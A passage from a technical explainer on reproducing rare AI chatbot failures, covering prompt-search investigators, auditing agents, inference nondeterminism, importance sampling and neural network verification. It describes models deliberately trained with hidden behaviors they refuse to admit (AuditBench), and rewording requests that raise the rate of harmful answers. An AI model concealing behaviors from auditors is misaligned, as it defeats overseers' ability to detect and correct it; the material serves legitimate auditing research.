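where H is the variety of its prompts. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt exactly as often as P(*x* | *y*) says it should. But in the web-text experiment, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ only 0.1. With so little weight on P(*x*), the meaningless string in the earlier table would beat the ordinary message, by −4.05 to −5.2 in base-10 logarithms. Li and colleagues' investigator rarely writes such strings, partly because it starts out as a model trained on natural text. Still, the setting favors prompts that work over prompts that people write. P(*x*) is also the target model's own estimate of how likely the text is, which may differ a lot from what customers type.

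Li and colleagues then gave the investigator descriptions of behavior instead of exact texts. In one test, it had to make the target state 3,600 common misconceptions, and at least one of 25 prompts succeeded for 85.2% of them. The first stage alone reached 81.7%, so most of the success came from learning to reverse ordinary conversations. In these tests the target always chose its most likely token, so the percentages don't show how often a failure would recur under random sampling. The target, a small model, also judged the results, so some of the counted successes may be wrong.

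For these descriptions, the investigator first wrote an answer that fit the description, then searched for a prompt that would produce it. Searching directly for prompts that the judge would score highly worked significantly worse. This is encouraging for field reports, because a screenshot already contains the answer.

The prompts did not transfer well to unrelated models. In a test with specific harmful sentences as targets, prompts that Li and colleagues had optimized for Llama-3.1 8B produced the exact sentence in 98.8% of cases on that model and 75.8% on a larger Llama. On the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did so in between 9% and 12% of cases. So the pharmacy probably couldn't search on an open model and expect the prompts it found to work on its own chatbot.

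Diffusion language models may offer a more direct way to find these prompts, because they fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In principle, such a model can be given an answer and fill in the prompt. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary chat training prevents this because it masks only the answers, and that training has to mask prompts as well. Investigators would still have to test the resulting prompts on the deployed chatbot, which may not give the same answer to them as the diffusion model would.

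### WeirdChat: searching in bulk

The closest successor in 2026 is *WeirdChat*, also from Transluce. In it, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) published more than 175,000 transcripts of unexpected behavior from six open-weight models, grouped into over 1,300 patterns. Some patterns are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. Others are odd, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about a lifeboat dilemma.

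One search method had access to the model's internals and evolved prompts toward a chosen behavior, while another wrote and tested very large numbers of prompts. A judge model used a list of yes/no questions to decide whether each answer showed the behavior. The searches often found answers that met the judge's criteria without showing the behavior. For example, an early list of questions for self-harm counted applying ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. People reviewed the hits in several rounds, and a language model rewrote the questions until the judge's decisions consistently matched the reviewers'.

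Graham and colleagues saw a similar problem in a search that used no judge. The search had to make "rash", meaning hasty, the more likely next word in a story about a politician's healthcare plan. It inserted words about shingles and fever, which changed the meaning of "rash" to a skin condition.

Chowdhury and colleagues also sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behavior occurs. Some behaviors appeared in about 1% of answers and others almost every time. This is close to measuring reproduction as a rate, but WeirdChat covers only single prompts, so it would not find a failure that depends on a forty-message conversation. It also starts from types of behavior the researchers chose rather than from individual field reports.

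### Automated auditors

Auditing agents conduct whole conversations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents, including an investigator that can chat with a model, analyze data and inspect the model's internals. In one example, the investigator found signs in a model's internals that it recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source agent that expands short instructions into multi-turn conversations and scores the transcripts for concerning or bizarre behavior.

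*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools on 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviors but not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

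| Tool, in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internals toward honesty | 22.3% |

Petri's overall figure combines very different results for different kinds of models. The investigator recognized models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37 with the transcripts. Petri had used its standard instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and the investigator spent time on ideas from the transcripts instead of exploring for itself. An investigator with a field report could write instructions about the reported situation,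 which might work considerably better.

Sampling user messages, where the target model writes what a user might say, is particularly useful for reproduction because it can reveal the context a behavior needs. One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat alone. When the target wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested whether such users got special treatment. It identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. This probably works because training on a narrow set of conversations leaves traces of them in the model. A failure that nobody trained into the pharmacy's chatbot may leave no such trace.

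The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behavior. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents describing the behavior, and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools revealing useful evidence often didn't help the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had plain text completion without a helper model, it never used the tool. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the researchers expect this gap to narrow as agents improve.

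Even with good evidence, the investigator often failed to identify the behavior. In one case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. The pharmacy's staff already know the behavior from the screenshot and have to find the context that produced it, a task AuditBench doesn't score.

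## Chance in the output: rare events and runs that cannot be repeated exactly

Suppose the pharmacy recovers the customer's full conversation from a backup, reruns the chatbot on it twenty times and gets a safe answer every time. If this were a Java crash, the staff could conclude that they were still missing part of the input. With a chatbot, they may have the right input but have run it too few times.

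### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The overall rate of a failure depends on how often each input *x* occurs and how often the model fails on it:

P(failure) = Σₓ P(*x*) · *p*(*x*)

Very different situations can produce the same overall rate. In each row of this table, the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in about ten of every million conversations.

| Situation | Elicitation probability | Twenty reruns of a reported conversation |
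|---|---|---|
| A rare input that reliably fails | 1 for ten conversations in a million, 0 for the rest | Twenty failures |
| An ordinary input that rarely fails | 1 in 100,000 for every conversation | A 0.02% chance of seeing any failure |
| A mixture | 1 in 200 for a thousand conversations in a million, 1 in 200,000 for the rest | About a 5% chance of seeing any failure |

EvoCrash and STAR were built to find a trigger, meaning a rare input that reliably causes a failure. If every conversation carries the same small risk of a bad answer, there is no trigger to find, and the pharmacy has to lower the risk in all conversations or catch bad answers before customers see them.

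The mixture is probably the most realistic of the three. In the table's version, the thousand riskier conversations make up 0.1% of the traffic but produce half of the failures. A reported conversation is therefore much better to test than a random one, even if twenty reruns don't reproduce the failure.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling, and fixing the seed repeats the same draws. Even with a fixed seed, the same request can produce a different answer because the probabilities can change slightly from run to run.

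The cause is rounding. Computers store decimals with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different results for 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, each addition gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230, so the result is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it rounds 1230 + 4 to 1230 and gets 8 from 4 + 4. It then adds these to get 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

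The order of addition can change with the number of users, because a server processes their requests together in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics chip adding four numbers. If only one request is waiting, the chip can split the sum between two of its processing units and then add the two results. If four requests are waiting, there is enough work to keep the units busy without splitting, so each unit adds whole sums from left to right.

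Individual users see outputs vary because the load on the server changes, and with it the batch size. Engineers often blame the timing of parallel processors, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. The AI company repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. A server given exactly the same set of requests also normally returns the same outputs. In the experiments of *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the content of the other requests in a batch never made a difference.

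Thinking Machines Lab also asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A rounding difference matters at such a point because two tokens have nearly equal scores, and every later token depends on the choice. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems.

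For a chatbot that samples at random, rounding probably has little effect on how often a failure occurs, because raising a token's score by 0.01 makes it only about 1% more likely relative to the others. But at temperature zero, rounding may be the only source of variation. A tester who sends one request at a time to a quiet server could get the same safe answer indefinitely, while a few customers at busy times get a different one.

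### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

The remedy, called batch invariance, is to make the server add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant kernels (the small programs that run on the chip), all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But a smaller model then took 55 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers, or 42 seconds with an improved kernel.

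The two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both now have such a mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as beta. An administrator turns it on with one setting, and a request with a fixed seed should then return the same answer even at a temperature of 0.7. SGLang's mode is off by default and accepts a separate seed for each request, according to its *Deterministic Inference*. DeepSeek-V4's developers built batch-invariant kernels into their whole system, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead when generating text as negligible.

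Others report much larger slowdowns. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang. Xin and colleagues, testing newer versions on several chips at once, found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable answers. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%.

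Several groups have found cheaper methods:

- Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but pad every batch to the same size while the model is generating text. This raised output by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels, though it works badly when few requests are running.
- *LLM-42* generates text the fast way, checks it with a slower repeatable computation, and goes back when the two disagree. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking by doing it only where the top-scoring tokens are nearly tied.
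- Xin and colleagues let the server keep many of its fast kernels but stop it from choosing among them according to the batch. Tuned for each load, this took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.

Two runs can differ in more than batch size. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define an inference system as deterministic if, with the model and setup fixed, the same prompt and the same random number generator state always give bit-for-bit identical scores. They tested the existing modes against this definition. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode passed with one type of attention kernel. With another, only 3 of 384 comparisons matched between scores computed while the model was writing a text and scores computed when it received the same text as a prompt. With Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, both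 modes had mismatches in every kind of test.

The comparison between writing and reading matters for reproduction because the chatbot originally wrote its replies one token at a time, but when the pharmacy reruns the final turn from a log, the server reads them as part of the prompt. This can change how the sums are rounded. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch in the last digits doesn't necessarily change the answer. Their system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than either program does with its standard settings.

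Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model across chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that small firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. To repeat the customer's answer exactly, the AI company would have to have been running in a repeatable mode on the day, and to have logged the seed and all of these details. (Investigators who only need the recorded output can serve it from the log instead of computing it again.)

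### What a fixed seed can't show

If the company can repeat the run, it can confirm that the chatbot gave this answer, which is useful when a screenshot might be fake. Engineers can also inspect the run as often as they like. But repeating the run doesn't show how likely the failure is to affect anyone else, because the next customer will normally get a different seed. One seed that produces the dangerous advice shows only that the elicitation probability is above zero, and it could be one in two or one in ten million.

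A fixed seed can also make an ineffective fix look successful. Suppose the staff add an irrelevant sentence to the system prompt. This shifts the probabilities slightly, which may change an early token and then the rest of the answer. The advice disappears from this run even though its probability is still 1 in 10,000.

Giving every customer the same seed wouldn't reduce the number who get bad advice either. With an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy should still expect about five failures in 50,000 conversations, averaged over the seeds it might have picked. But the input alone would now determine whether a conversation fails, so each failure would recur on every rerun and be easier to reproduce.

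### How many runs it takes

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the investigator needs this to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So the answer is roughly 3/*p*.

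| Elicitation probability | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

At an assumed cost of one cent per run, testing for a 1-in-10,000 failure would take about 30,000 runs and cost the pharmacy about $300. Testing for a one-in-a-million failure would cost about $30,000. The runs need different seeds. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the request specifies another, so all 30,000 runs would produce the same answer with the default setting.

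By the same formula, if 30,000 runs produce no failure, the staff can be 95% confident that the elicitation probability is below about 1 in 10,000, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes many more runs than seeing it once. With *k* observed failures, the typical relative error in the estimated rate is about 1/√*k*. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give an estimated rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about a million runs if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

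### How chance misleads the search

An evolutionary search has to compare candidates, and a few runs per candidate give it very little to go on. Take two candidate conversations with true rates of 2% and 1%, each run 20 times. The probability that both score zero is

0.98²⁰ × 0.99²⁰ = 0.668 × 0.818 ≈ 0.55

The better candidate scores higher in only 28% of comparisons, and the worse one scores higher in 13%. In the other 59% they tie, mostly at zero, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Ranking these two correctly 95% of the time would take about 800 runs of each.

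The problem gets worse with more candidates, because the search picks the highest score. If all 50 candidates in a generation have a true rate of 1%, there is a 57% chance that at least one fails twice or more in 20 runs, which the search would record as a rate of 10% or higher. EvoCrash keeps the best 50 of its old and new tests, which is safe in Java because a test's score normally stays the same. In the chatbot search, a candidate with one lucky score could survive for many generations and displace better ones. The search should rerun the survivors in each generation and combine the old and new results. Reporting the final rate from new runs avoids the same bias.

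A search can use a limited budget better by spending more runs on promising candidates. Suppose one of 50 candidates fails 20% of the time and the others fail 1% of the time. The search could run each candidate 10 times and drop those that never fail. On average, about five of the 1% candidates would remain, and the 20% candidate would have an 89% chance of remaining. With 500 runs left from a budget of 1,000, the search could then run each remaining candidate about 90 more times, enough to distinguish 20% from 1% easily. The drawback is that the first round has an 11% chance of dropping the best candidate. If every candidate got 20 runs instead, the chance that the best one never failed would be 1%.

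Jones and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut. Their forecasts depend only on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so a tester could stop sampling early from queries unlikely to be among them. In one experiment, the researchers began with 100 outputs per query and took 500 only for topics where fewer than ten queries had produced the behavior.

This doesn't help if every candidate has a rate near 1 in 10,000. The search then needs a graded score, such as a judge's partial marks or the log-probability of the reported answer. Jones and colleagues also use the probability of one telling word, given the text before it. For the pharmacy chatbot, this might be the probability of "stop" after "For your blood pressure tablets, I suggest you". Such probabilities are much higher than those of whole answers, and computing one takes only a single pass through the network. But the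 score is conditional on that opening, which the chatbot may almost never write.

### Importance sampling

A graded score can rank candidates, but it doesn't show how often the model gives the dangerous advice in any wording. Importance sampling can estimate that rate without tens of thousands of runs. The tester samples from a proposal model that fails much more often and then corrects for the difference. If P(*o* | *x*) is the target model's probability of an output, *q*(*o* | *x*) the proposal model's and B the failure check, then

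*p*(*x*) = E[B(*o*) · P(*o* | *x*) / *q*(*o* | *x*)], with *o* sampled from *q*

This fraction is the output's weight. The tester draws *k* outputs, adds up the weights of those that fail the check, and divides the sum by *k*. The resulting estimate is correct on average. Transluce's propensity bound instead averages the logarithm of a similar ratio, which gives a lower bound.

Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous advice with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the proposal model gives it 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the proposal model produces about 100 dangerous answers. If it raises the probability of every dangerous answer by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimated probability is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the chatbot itself would most likely have produced no dangerous answers.

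The method works badly if the proposal model fails in a different way from the target. Say the chatbot's dangerous answers are nearly always hedged ("perhaps leave out the tablets for a few days"), while the proposal model's are nearly always blunt:

| Dangerous answer | Chatbot's probability | Proposal model's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.000001 | 0.199 | 0.000005 |
| Hedged | 0.000099 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

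A set of 500 samples will contain no hedged answer 61% of the time, and the estimate will then be about one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. If the set contains exactly one, the estimate will be about twice the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but any single estimate is likely to be far too low. If the proposal model could never produce the hedged answer, the average would also be wrong.

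The ideal proposal model would write only failing answers, each with a probability proportional to the target model's probability of writing it. Nobody can build this model directly, so Angell and colleagues approximate it by steering the target model, which requires no training. They measure how the network's average internal activity differs between a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, then shift its activity along that difference while it writes.

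Steering harder makes failures more common but also makes the model less like the original, which increases the error. To reduce this difference, Angell and colleagues can mix the steered and original models' probabilities at every token. They can also let the steered model write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, the token probabilities match the original model's, so the weight depends only on the first few tokens. An automatic procedure uses a tenth of the queries to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

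Using these steered models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tried questions closer to the pharmacy's case, which don't ask for anything harmful but might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the failures were rarest.

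The brute-force figures used for comparison came from 10,000 samples per query. A query with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about one failure on average in that many samples, so the comparison is noisy at rates that low. Direct sampling can't provide a check at all on much smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion reported for one query.

Angell and colleagues tested five models on the 313 harmful requests, and all five showed the gap between single answers and repeated samples already described for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B.

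| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, always choosing the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column. With repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. The judge, a small model trained for this task, may have wrongly flagged some of the rarest answers as harmful.

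To test the effect of rewording, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed the overall pattern. When each request was run 100 times on Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites got at least one harmful answer. If the pharmacy has to reconstruct the customer's messages, it should therefore test many plausible wordings instead of estimating the rate precisely for one.

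The AI company could use this method, but the pharmacy couldn't do so on its own, because steering requires access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering. If the earlier messages are fixed, a forty-message conversation is still one input with one answer. If the chatbot also has to write its eighteen earlier replies, the weight becomes a product of nineteen ratios, and small mismatches between the models could compound and make the estimates very unreliable.

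### Forecasting from the worst queries

A single field report also raises the question of how often the failure will occur among conversations that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues studied how to forecast this from a small sample. They distinguish the elicitation probability of the single worst query, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once. That last quantity is

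1 − Πᵢ (1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ))

The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a high threshold measures how common it is for an input to fail reliably. The chance of at least one failure across many conversations also depends on ordinary inputs that rarely fail. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability. For example, if each of 50,000 conversations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

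Their forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate rare floods from short records. Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. It is roughly the worst that a tester should expect among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues found that it grows in a regular way:

−ln Q(*n*) = C · *n*^(−*d*)

*C* and *d* are positive constants that depend on the model, the behavior and the kind of query. To estimate them, Jones and colleagues give each query the score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. They then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

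Here is an invented example. Suppose the worst elicitation probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 conversations and about 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a third less. Under the formula, it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase:

| Number of conversations | Exponent | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
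| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 conversations once would probably see no failure. But the forecast suggests that 100,000 conversations would include at least one that fails in about 1 of every 60 runs.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information to Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecasts for the worst query were that close in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses were large. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues'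 method, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a search budget on many test queries from a cheap model or fewer from a more expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time. A search for the pharmacy's missing messages could use the same method to choose between two models that write candidates.

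The main weakness was that most experiments measured elicitation probability as the probability of one fixed sentence, because repeated sampling took too much compute. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku did use repeated sampling. Its forecasts of whether the worst query would fail in more than half of its runs were correct 75% of the time.

Angell and colleagues address this by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They split 7,725 reworded requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for testing, and used the first group to predict the worst case in the second. If F(*t*) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most *t*, the chance that the worst of *n* new queries exceeds *t* is

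1 − F(*t*)ⁿ

The predictions fit the held-out requests well. But this formula gives zero for any threshold above the highest probability in the evaluation set, so unlike Jones and colleagues' straight line, it can't forecast a query worse than those already measured. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the straight-line method but did not test this.

Both methods assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. The pharmacy could draw its sample from real conversations about medicines, but it would need a new forecast after changing the system prompt, the documents or the model.

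## Symbolic reasoning about neural networks

Running a chatbot many times shows how often it fails, but only on the contexts somebody has tried. STAR derives the inputs that lead to a failure from the program's code, so it could also cover inputs nobody has tried. A neural network is also a program, and the same derivation works for a very small network.

### A network with four paths

Many networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. This amounts to an `if` statement, so a ReLU network is a program with one branch per unit. Here is an invented network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

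```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose the network fails whenever *y* is at least 0.8. As with the `createColor` crash, the analysis works backward from the failure condition through each branch. If both units are on, then *y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = 2*x*₁ − 1, so *y* ≥ 0.8 becomes *x*₁ ≥ 0.9. The table shows the same calculation for all four on/off patterns.

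| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | *y* | Needed for failure | Example (*x*₁, *x*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1 | 2*x*₁ − 1 | *x*₁ ≥ 0.9 | (0.95, 0.5) gives 0.9 |
| On | Off | *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1 | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ 0.8 | (0.9, 0.05) gives 0.85 |
| Off | On | *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1.8 | (0.85, 0.97) gives 0.82 |
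| Off | Off | *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0.8, which is impossible | None |

The three feasible patterns together describe every failing input. The failing inputs are those with *x*₁ ≥ 0.9, plus two small triangles where *x*₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9. They make up 11% of the possible inputs, so the analysis shows how common the failure is as well as how to trigger it.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that compute such sets for larger networks. NNV can construct the complete set of failing inputs when an exact analysis is feasible. CORA encloses the set in simpler shapes and refines them step by step.

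### Avoiding the full list of patterns

A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They wanted to check 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

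Their tool, Reluplex, avoids checking the patterns one by one. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values at first don't have to match the ReLU function. It then fixes the mismatches using the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It assumes that a particular unit is on or off only when necessary, and backtracks if the assumption leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

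Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, makes part of this search more like EvoCrash's. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that version 2.0 adds up the gaps between each ReLU's assigned output and the output its input should produce, then tries to reduce the total. When the total is zero, the assigned values describe a real run of the network.

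The most successful tools now use bound propagation, which calculates the range that each number in the network can take. In the small network, *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. So does h2, which means *y* can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but loose. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation doesn't account for h1 and h2 depending on the same inputs.

A method called CROWN keeps track of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If a unit's sum *z* lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (*z* + 1)/2. This gives

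*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 = *x*₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

Here *x*₂ cancels out, and the bound falls from 2 to 1.5. This proves that *y* never reaches 1.6, but not that it never reaches 1.2. To prove the second claim, the tool has to branch. Analyzing the "on" and "off" cases separately for both units gives the exact maximum of 1.

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, branches where they are still too loose, and processes thousands of the resulting cases at once on a graphics chip. Bound propagation without branching never declares an unsafe network safe, but it may give no answer. Verifiers for large networks usually have this limitation, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

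Concolic testing, which combines concrete and symbolic execution, searches for one failing input at a time and doesn't try to prove that none exists. Suppose it starts by running the small network on (0.2, 0.5). Both units are off, and the solver finds that no input with this pattern can fail. The tool then flips one condition, so that h1 is on and h2 stays off, and asks the solver for an input with *y* ≥ 0.8. The solver might return (0.9, 0.05), and the tool confirms the failure by running the network on that input. Each step is easy because a fixed pattern leaves only linear inequalities. But if the tool finds nothing after a million patterns, the failure may still lie in a pattern it hasn't tried.

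### What the tools can verify

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each requiring a tool to prove a property of a network or find an input that violated it. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%) and gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck, which its two developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
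|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

These rates depend heavily on how the organizers and participants chose the problems, so the 94% rate does not apply to neural networks in general. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Tools have still made progress on ACAS Xu. Some of its problems originally took days, and three tools have now solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

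The sentence classifiers are the closest to the pharmacy's problem, since one of them sorts questions for a medical chatbot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The tools check whether the small network correctly classifies every point in a box around the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases. They found misclassified points in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a misclassified point may not correspond to any sentence, and the check doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

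Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, are much harder to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and the problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. This is weak evidence, because the people who set the problems had removed those where they could find a violation, so a wrong answer of "safe" would rarely be caught.

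In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified properties of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and tried GPT-2 medium (355 million). On the medium model they certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Their results across several layers are not quite proofs, because they rely on an error term estimated by sampling, with a safety margin.

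The guarantees cover only very small changes. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues let these numbers vary. By their own calibration, typical variations were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No other text falls within that range, so the guarantees don't cover what happens if a user changes a word.

Deployed models are also far larger. Qwen3-235B, which Thinking Machines Lab used in its test of repeated answers, has 235 billion parameters, about 660 times as many as GPT-2 medium and three million times as many as the vision transformers. Memory is an obstacle even before the number of patterns matters. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, standard bound propagation needs the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics chip. Their methods spread this data over two chips, which cut peak memory by a third to a half.

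### STAR's assumptions and the pharmacy chatbot

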